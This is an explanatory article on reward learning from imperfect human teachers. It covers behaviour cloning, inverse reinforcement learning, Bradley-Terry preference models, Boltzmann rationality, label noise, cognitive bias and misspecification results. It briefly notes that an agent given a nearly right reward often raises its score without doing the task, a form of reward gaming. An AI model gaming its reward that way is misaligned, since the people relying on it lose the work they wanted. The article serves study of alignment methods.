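# Learning from Noisy or Irrational Human Demonstrations and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning

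## What do learning algorithms assume about the people who teach them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen), takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. A *policy* is the rule that links each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

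Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. If a formula over a robot's sensor readings is only nearly right, the agent will often raise its score without doing the task. Researchers therefore turn to people, who can teach an agent in two main ways. A person can perform the task while its states and actions are recorded, which produces a *demonstration*. Or a person can watch two short clips of behaviour, called *segments*, and judge which is better. That judgement is a *preference label*, and whoever gives it (usually a person, sometimes a program or another AI model) is the *teacher*.

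Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes four drawbacks. They do not reliably determine a reward function, they require someone who can do the task well, an agent that learns from them struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. A preference label demands less of the person, since someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognize one. But each label conveys very little, at most which of two clips the person preferred.

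People make mistakes both when they demonstrate a task and when they state preferences. An algorithm that learns from them therefore needs an assumption about how their behaviour relates to what they want, even if the designer never wrote it down. How much harm human error does depends largely on how wrong that assumption is.

### Three ways to learn from a person

Behaviour cloning is the oldest and simplest method. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and it assumes that every recorded action is correct. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a car at a crossroads, where the learner receives "turn right" as a hard label with no indication of how close the decision was. If the demonstrator takes a wrong turn at that junction one time in five, a perfectly trained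 stochastic clone will do the same. The clone also adds errors of its own, because a small deviation brings it into states that no demonstration covers, where it performs worse and deviates further. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that many methods still assume fully optimal demonstrations, although practical recordings often contain noisy or poor actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that the demonstrator appears to pursue and then trains a policy on that reward. However, many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every action optimal. Early methods handled this by matching *feature counts* (for a driver, how many miles of motorway or how many left turns a route contains) or by searching for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Suboptimal demonstrations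 cause problems for both approaches, because many different mixtures of policies match the feature counts, and there may be no reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly the best.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature counts, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, which adds no preference that the data do not require. The result has a simple form. If $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward of a path $\zeta$, then

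$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp R(\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp R(\zeta')}$$

Under this model, equally good paths are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The algorithm then picks the reward weights that make the recorded paths most probable. A clumsy detour is improbable but no longer rules out the correct reward, and an agent that later maximizes the learned reward need not repeat it.

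The 2008 test used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. On one split of the data, with 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that always predicted the fastest route. Later work refined the method for environments that involve chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why, in these environments, the entropy should measure only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent could know at each step, and not the randomness of the world. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still cover the approach.

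Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a judge. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible. The predictions come from a reward model, a neural network.
2. The system picks pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to the teacher. The teacher picks one, marks them as equal, or declares them incomparable, in which case the system drops the pair.
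3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the labels so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

Because the loop keeps running, the teacher judges the agent's current behaviour. However, each label covers a whole clip and does not show which moment decided the teacher's choice. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists this as a general difficulty, because the algorithm has to work out which states and actions earned the preference.

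To learn from the labels, the reward model must also predict them. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of predicted rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)]\right)}$$

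This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work on the same idea: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss over the database $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in \mathcal D} \left[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

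where $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the teacher chose segment 1, (0, 1) for segment 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Suppose the reward model puts segment 1 ahead by 1. A label that agrees adds 0.31 to the loss and a label that disagrees adds 1.31. With a predicted lead of 5 the two figures are 0.007 and 5.007. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore pulls on the reward model far harder than a wrong label on a close one.

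### Boltzmann rationality

The path formula of Ziebart and colleagues and the Bradley-Terry formula have the same shape, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both are cases of one model. A person chooses an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal C}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

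For a preference label, the set of options contains the two segments shown to the person. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have performed, which the designer has to guess. If a driver doesn't take a shortcut because they have never heard of it, an algorithm that includes the shortcut in the set will wrongly count the omission as evidence against the shortcut.

Researchers call this assumption *Boltzmann rationality*, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles it resembles. The number β is the rationality parameter. With two options the formula depends only on β times the gap in reward between them:

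| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

The entries are the probability of choosing the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, however much the options differ in reward. As β grows, the choices approach perfect optimality, and in the limit each choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must have at least as much reward as every other. Hard constraints are brittle with human data. If a teacher strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can satisfy all three labels. With a finite β, the same labels are unlikely but still possible.

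β and the scale of the reward are also impossible to tell apart from choices alone, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. A careless teacher with strong preferences and a careful teacher with mild ones can produce identical labels. In practice designers fix β, often at 1, and let the reward model absorb the difference.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model by deriving it as the highest-entropy distribution for someone who settles for "good enough", whose choices fall short of the best by a set amount on average. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is only one plausible model of noisy choice. Random-utility models, common in marketing research, have people maximize a value that varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the distribution of that variation need not yield the Boltzmann formula. The formula's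 predictions also depend on whether it is applied to whole sequences of actions or to each action separately. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. Applying the formula to whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Applying it to each turn separately, as some other inverse reinforcement learning methods do, gives one half to the route with a different first turn and a quarter to each of the others.

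For someone teaching by preference labels, the model makes three assumptions. First, all the labels reflect one reward function. Second, the teacher judges a clip by its total reward, regardless of when in the clip that reward occurs (the B-Pref benchmark of Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) relaxes this with a discount that favours the last moments). Third, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the difference in reward between the two clips, so the teacher often errs when the clips are close and almost never when one is clearly better. Neither the camera angle nor eye-catching movement is assumed to affect the label.

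### Random noise and systematic error

The last of those assumptions fails even for simple slips. Christiano and colleagues observed that human raters have a constant chance of error that does not fall to zero even when the better option is obvious, so they altered the formula to assume that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. Such errors are *random noise*, meaning that their probability does not depend on what the teacher is judging.

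Its effect is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the probability that the teacher's judgement favours the better segment, and suppose that each label then flips with probability ε. The better segment wins either when the judgement is right and the label survives, or when the judgement is wrong and the label flips:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting one half shows what the noise does to the majority:

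$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as ε is below one half, the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)$ is positive, so the better segment keeps its majority, though by a smaller margin. With $p$ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.68. Answering at random 10% of the time is the same as flipping 5% of labels, because half of the random answers are right anyway. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same relation for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

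More labels can make up for a smaller majority. The number needed to settle a comparison grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so it is about 2.8 times as high at ε = 0.2 as at ε = 0, and 25 times as high at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 there is no majority, so more labels don't help.

Random noise does some harm even with unlimited data, though, if the algorithm ignores it. Take two pairs with true reward gaps of 1 and 3 and flip 10% of the labels. A reward model that fits the observed rates exactly, with β = 1, will recover gaps of 0.78 and 1.83. The order survives, but large differences shrink more than small ones, and an agent that has to trade one reward against another will get some of the trades wrong. When the flip rate is known there is an exact remedy, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*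 (2026) both present. If $L$ is the loss on the label as recorded and $L'$ the loss on the reversed label, training uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average over the flips, the terms in the wrong direction cancel, leaving the loss on the clean label. The *Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the correction is stable. The correction grows without bound as the flip rate ε approaches one half.

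If the error rate depends on the pair, written $e(\sigma^1, \sigma^2)$, the algebra is the same, but $e$ can exceed one half for some pairs. For example, a teacher comparing clips of a robot stacking plates might usually fail to notice a wobble when the arm moves fast. For a slow, steady clip against a fast, wobbly one, $p$ might be 0.8 and $e$ 0.7, and the steady clip then wins only 38% of the time. It may still come out ahead by chance in ten labels, but almost certainly not in a thousand, because extra labels bring the observed rate closer to 0.38. This is *systematic error*, and collecting more labels of the same kind makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

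An average error rate can hide the problem completely. If $e$ is 0.9 on a tenth of the pairs and zero on the rest, 9% of the labels are wrong overall, but the majority label is wrong on a tenth of the pairs. Random noise at 9% would leave every majority label correct. The mistake also spreads to segments that no teacher has seen, because a reward model that has learned to reward speed will reward it there too.

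Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats departures from the true reward as uniform random noise, while cognitive biases push in particular directions. A short calculation supports them. Suppose the teacher responds to the true reward gap $\Delta r$ plus a bias $\Delta b$, so that the better segment wins with probability $1/(1+\exp(-\beta[\Delta r + \Delta b]))$. If the bias outweighs the true gap and points the other way, the teacher is wrong more than half the time at any positive β, and a more consistent teacher (one with a higher β) is wrong more often. Assuming a low β for such labels can usefully reduce their influence on the reward model, but it cannot correct their direction.

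Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy can give worse estimates of the reward than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. They also found that a correct model of the irrationality can make the behaviour more informative than a perfectly rational person's. Such a model is hard to get because an ordinary goal pursued badly can produce the same behaviour as an odd goal pursued well.

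### How people fall short

Chan and colleagues organize human failings around the equation that a perfectly rational planner would solve. The value of a state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

that is, take the best action, given the true chances of each next state $s'$, the true reward, and a sensible discount on the future. People can depart from each part of it.

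Slips are departures from the "max" in which the person knows the better option but fails to take it, as when a teacher means to choose the left-hand clip and presses the key for the right. Slips are the failing closest to random noise, and the one that the flip-rate algebra describes well. Limited skill produces both random and systematic errors. A learner driver may stall at the lights now and then, which is more or less random, but may also take every left turn too wide, and a behaviour-cloning algorithm will learn the wide turn as correct.

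Short-sightedness changes the discount on future rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes someone who would rather eat at a vegetarian café, sets off for it, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The route fits poorly with a steady preference for either doughnuts or the café, so an algorithm that does not model temptation will misjudge what the person values. False beliefs, on the other hand, change the probabilities $P$. For example, a commuter queues on the ring road because she has not heard that the bridge reopened last week. An observer who assumes she knows would think she likes the ring road.

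Cognitive biases can distort any of the terms, and people often share them, so asking more people does not average them out. Horter and colleagues describe a doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart and discounts later signs of heart failure. They also cite the "Linda problem" of Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in which people read about a bright, politically engaged woman. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

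People can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 taxi passengers always prefer the quicker ride and 40 always prefer the gentler one. Their pooled labels favour speed 60% of the time. From these labels, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 infers a reward gap of 0.41, the same gap it would infer from a single, nearly indifferent passenger who chose the quicker ride 60% of the time. The agent therefore learns a mild preference for speed that none of the passengers has.

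## Can a person's goals be recovered from irrational behaviour?

Whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover a person's goals depends on what it assumes about how goals become actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the link between goals and actions a *planner*, a function $p$ that maps a reward function $R$ to a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes the person's skill, habits, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

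Suppose that Anna always picks A over B. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

| Anna's planner | Her reward for A | Her reward for B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the most reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Takes the option with the least reward | 0 | 1 | A |
| Takes A out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | A |

Suppose Anna repeatedly chooses A over B. An assistant that assumes she is rational will bring her A. If it assumes she is anti-rational, it will bring her B. If it assumes she chooses out of habit, it has no reason to bring her either one. Her choices fit all three assumptions equally well.

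Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, namely one that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. More data cannot help, because they already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

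Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder ambiguity, which remains even when the observer knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which links economists' models of choice over time to inverse reinforcement learning, reports two remedies. The data determine the reward exactly if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. And a learned reward transfers to new environments if the observed ones have linearly independent transition matrices, meaning roughly that no environment's dynamics are a blend of the others'. Neither condition helps when the planner is unknown. If Anna sought the least reward instead of the most, and her reward function also changed sign, she would behave the same way in every environment.

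The possible loss is large. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent makes a single choice between A and B, the worst mistake loses 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that for any policy, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the agent's loss at least half of the worst possible.

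### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

An obvious reply is that the anti-rational Anna looks contrived. Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this reply using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A simplicity prior based on it halves an explanation's probability with every extra bit of program. Their argument has three steps:

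1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the person. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs at most a few more instructions.
2. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines the planner that always returns this policy with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward.
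3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.

The correct pair can't be much shorter than these, and it is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways a person's bid for chocolates and how much it sways their bid for wine. If such details take 100 extra bits, the prior makes the correct pair about $10^{30}$ times less probable than a degenerate one. The claim that the correct pair is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the detail in human biases, evidence that people disagree (even with their earlier selves) about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple method for separating bias from desire.

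The argument about the sign-flipped pair doesn't rely on a conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions, so the flipped pair is about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

The phrase "a few instructions" is the weak point, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, one in which the conversions above are short. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Including running time still leaves the habit planner with a good score, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner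 and reward to be equally complex still allows a degenerate explanation that uses habit in some states and rewards tailored to the behaviour in the others.

### Which assumptions would help

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational Anna. Boltzmann rationality is a much stronger assumption because it specifies the whole planner.

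A person's goals might also be inferred from how they reach a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that only four tens can beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. These opposite rewards lead to the same action through different reasoning. An observer who could see the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step referred to, could tell which outcome she wants.

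The planner includes the agent's beliefs, which are also hard to recover from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity about rewards to *world models*, an agent's beliefs about what causes what. Several world models can fit the same behaviour but imply different actions once the environment changes. This strengthens the earlier negative results, because even an observer who knew the reward could not always predict what the agent would do in a new environment.

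*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition under which knowing a teacher's beliefs is enough to recover their goals. For example, a teacher might score a dishwashing robot through a camera that shows only the fronts of the plates, and assume that the backs are equally clean. The scores then show how much the teacher values a clean front and back together, but not how much they value each, so an agent that trades clean backs for clean fronts could go badly wrong. The paper calls a belief model *complete* if every change to the reward that alters the true returns also alters the teacher's scores, which removes this ambiguity. However, the condition takes the belief model as given, so the teacher's beliefs must still be found out.

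### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, which lets an algorithm pool evidence across tasks. This does not rule out the sign-flipped explanation, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward on some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

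Both algorithms represent the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculations of a planning algorithm. The first algorithm, used when the rewards for some tasks are known, fits the network to the demonstrator's behaviour on those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour on the remaining tasks. The second, used when no rewards are known, trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

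The tests used random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Each algorithm had 8,000 policies from a simulated demonstrator. When the rewards were known, it learned the planner from 7,000 of these policies. The six kinds of demonstrator included an optimal one, a short-sighted one, one that was overconfident about where a move would lead, and one that was underconfident about it. The other two could be tempted by nearby rewards, but one of them foresaw the temptation and planned around it. Each kind also had a noisy version, which chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

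The table gives the true reward that an optimal planner collected when it pursued the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 10 runs:

| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
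| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because replacing the network with exact planning raised the score on an optimal demonstrator by about ten points, more than learning the bias had raised it. The exact planner also beat both learned planners on every other noise-free demonstrator. Exact planning helps only when its assumption about noise is roughly right. Its advantage disappeared with noisy demonstrators, and it scored below 9% on two of them.

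Without the near-optimal start, the algorithm collected only 2.6% of the possible reward but predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. This result illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice, because it shows that accurate predictions of a person's actions are little evidence that the algorithm has inferred their goals correctly.

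These demonstrators were programs, and real people may not show the same bias from one task to the next. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) removes the need for the imperfect network planner by training a model to predict the reward directly from behaviour, but it still needs tasks with known rewards. Earlier methods assumed that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and infers rewards from someone who is still learning the task.

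### What a known bias can reveal

If the observer does know the planner, irrational behaviour can be more useful than perfect behaviour. Chan and colleagues prove this with a single choice between two options. Let the first have reward θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second reward 0. A perfect chooser takes the first option every time, whatever θ is. The observer learns which option is better but nothing about the size of the gap. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1 takes the first option with probability

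$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \theta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The four values of θ give rates of 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so a 73% rate means the gap is 1. We can infer the size of the gap from how often people make errors because they make fewer when more is at stake.

The size of the gap matters when the agent has to act in a new environment. Chan and colleagues construct environments where the agent must choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble. In one, the gamble gives a reward of θ with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, so it is worth taking only if θ is above 1.5. The agent could never learn whether θ is above 1.5 by watching a perfect chooser.

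The calculation requires an accurate estimate of how often the person chooses each option. Telling a gap of 1 from a gap of 2, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 70 observed choices, and telling 3 from 4 takes about 370. The calculation also requires β, which the observer cannot determine from choices alone. Without β, the observer can still learn how large one gap is relative to another, which a perfect chooser's behaviour would not reveal.

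Systematic errors can also make a person's goals easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a lane, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching reduced an observer's uncertainty about the weight by only 0.3%. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by half, because that driver went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested revealed more about the goal than perfect rationality did, at some setting.

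The observer in these simulations knew the bias exactly, which nobody does with a real person. Chan and colleagues therefore also tested an observer that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount.

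### What a wrong model costs

That result suggests that a roughly correct model might be good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one theorem that supports this idea and one that counts against it.

The negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model of the person, any set of recorded actions and any error tolerance, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every reward, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is also the one this demonstrator is most likely to take. The proof gives the demonstrator a tall, very narrow spike of probability at exactly the recorded actions, and only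 under the true reward. A narrow enough spike barely changes the overall behaviour, but it changes which reward best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since someone who often steers at 10.00 degrees would normally also steer at 10.01.

Their positive theorem rules out spikes of this kind. It requires that one reward explain the data best and that the policies, both real and assumed, be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. The curve then has at most one peak. Under these conditions the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

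$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions and is zero when the two agree. The bound averages it over the states that the person visits. As the model improves, the limit on the error shrinks.

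How useful this result is depends on $c$. In the two-option choice above, $c$ is the smallest value of $\beta^2P(1-P)$ over the possible gaps. With β = 1 and gaps of at most 1, the factor $2/c$ is about 10. If gaps can reach 4, it is about 113, because a person who almost never errs gives the observer few errors from which to estimate the gap. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up has two peaks.

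They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person has false beliefs about how the environment responds, the divergence is at most $2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the error in those beliefs, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. In their gridworld, with five actions, a goal reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that multiplier is 75,000. The divergence therefore vanishes as the false belief does, but the bound isn't useful for estimating how large the resulting error will be at any given moment.

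Their experiments were more encouraging. In three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. For a test with human data, they recorded 10 Lunar Lander players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash short of the pad, and trained a behaviour-cloning policy on the pooled recordings. As they moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards this clone, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. But the reward had only one unknown number, and each step moved the model straight towards the right answer, which a designer trying to improve a model of human behaviour wouldn't know.

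Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test: which wrong models are *certain* to do no harm, whatever algorithm uses them? They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and behaviour that the assumed model considers possible. They count an inferred reward as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Two rewards do this exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

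- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for some function Φ of the state, so that whatever the agent gains by entering a state it gives back on leaving;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Suppose that the assumed model of human behaviour, if correct, identifies the reward up to certain changes, such as rescaling. Skalse and Abate show that the model is then robust to a person's departure from it if and only if the person acts exactly as the model predicts they would if their reward were changed in one of these ways. A wrong β meets this condition because it only rescales the reward.

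Assuming the wrong discount factor distorts the inferred rewards in a way that no single rescaling can undo, because the distortion depends on the delay. Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 per step and is choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 that is 20 steps away. An observer who assumes 0.98 will infer that the distant reward is worth 3 × (0.9/0.98)²⁰, or about 0.55, and will rank it below the immediate one. Even mistaking 0.97 for 0.98 shrinks the inferred value of a reward 20 steps away by 19% and that of one 100 steps away by 64%.

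Any change in the ranking counts as failing this test, so the error behind a failure may be small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, examines the size of the error and also covers small disturbances to the policy and wrong parameter values. It concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines these conditions with the older results on ambiguity.

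Hong and colleagues' positive theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because it bounds the average error when the reward is identifiable and behaviour responds smoothly to it, while Skalse and Abate want a guarantee without those conditions. A designer can reasonably expect a more accurate model of people to give more accurate rewards on average, but the model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that the reward it produces is safe to optimize.

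More recent results help distinguish the errors that matter from those that don't. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the demonstrator follows the assumed noisy-optimal model and only the assumed noise level is wrong, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes very little loss. This holds as long as the rescaled reward stays within the range that the algorithm considers.

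*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. In a test with four options and 2,000 rounds, the observer misjudged how uncertain the learner was at the start. The observer's errors were largest early and generally shrank with more observations. But when the observer was wrong about how the learner turned beliefs into choices, an error remained.

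*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. *Statistical* misspecification means the algorithm's functions are too limited to represent the right answer. A more flexible model can fix this. *Behavioural* misspecification means the person does not decide in the way the model assumes. Even if the algorithm then perfectly estimates the reward implied by its model, that reward may not be the person's own.

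### One β for several kinds of feedback

A wrong β can do more than rescale the reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal and colleagues found through simulations and a user study that overestimating β can seriously damage both the inferred reward and the behaviour based on it.

The two findings are compatible, because rescaling works only if the reward's scale is not fixed. Suppose the algorithm knows that the rewards of A and B differ by exactly 1 and must infer which is better. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by $e^{\beta}$. If a person picks A three times out of five, an algorithm that assumes β = 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for A, while one that assumes β = 5 gives 148 to 1. If the person's real β is 0.2, they pick the better option only 55% of the time. The worse option then gets the majority in 41% of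 such sets of five choices, and the algorithm that assumes β = 5 becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. Setting β too low wastes information, but later choices can still correct the algorithm.

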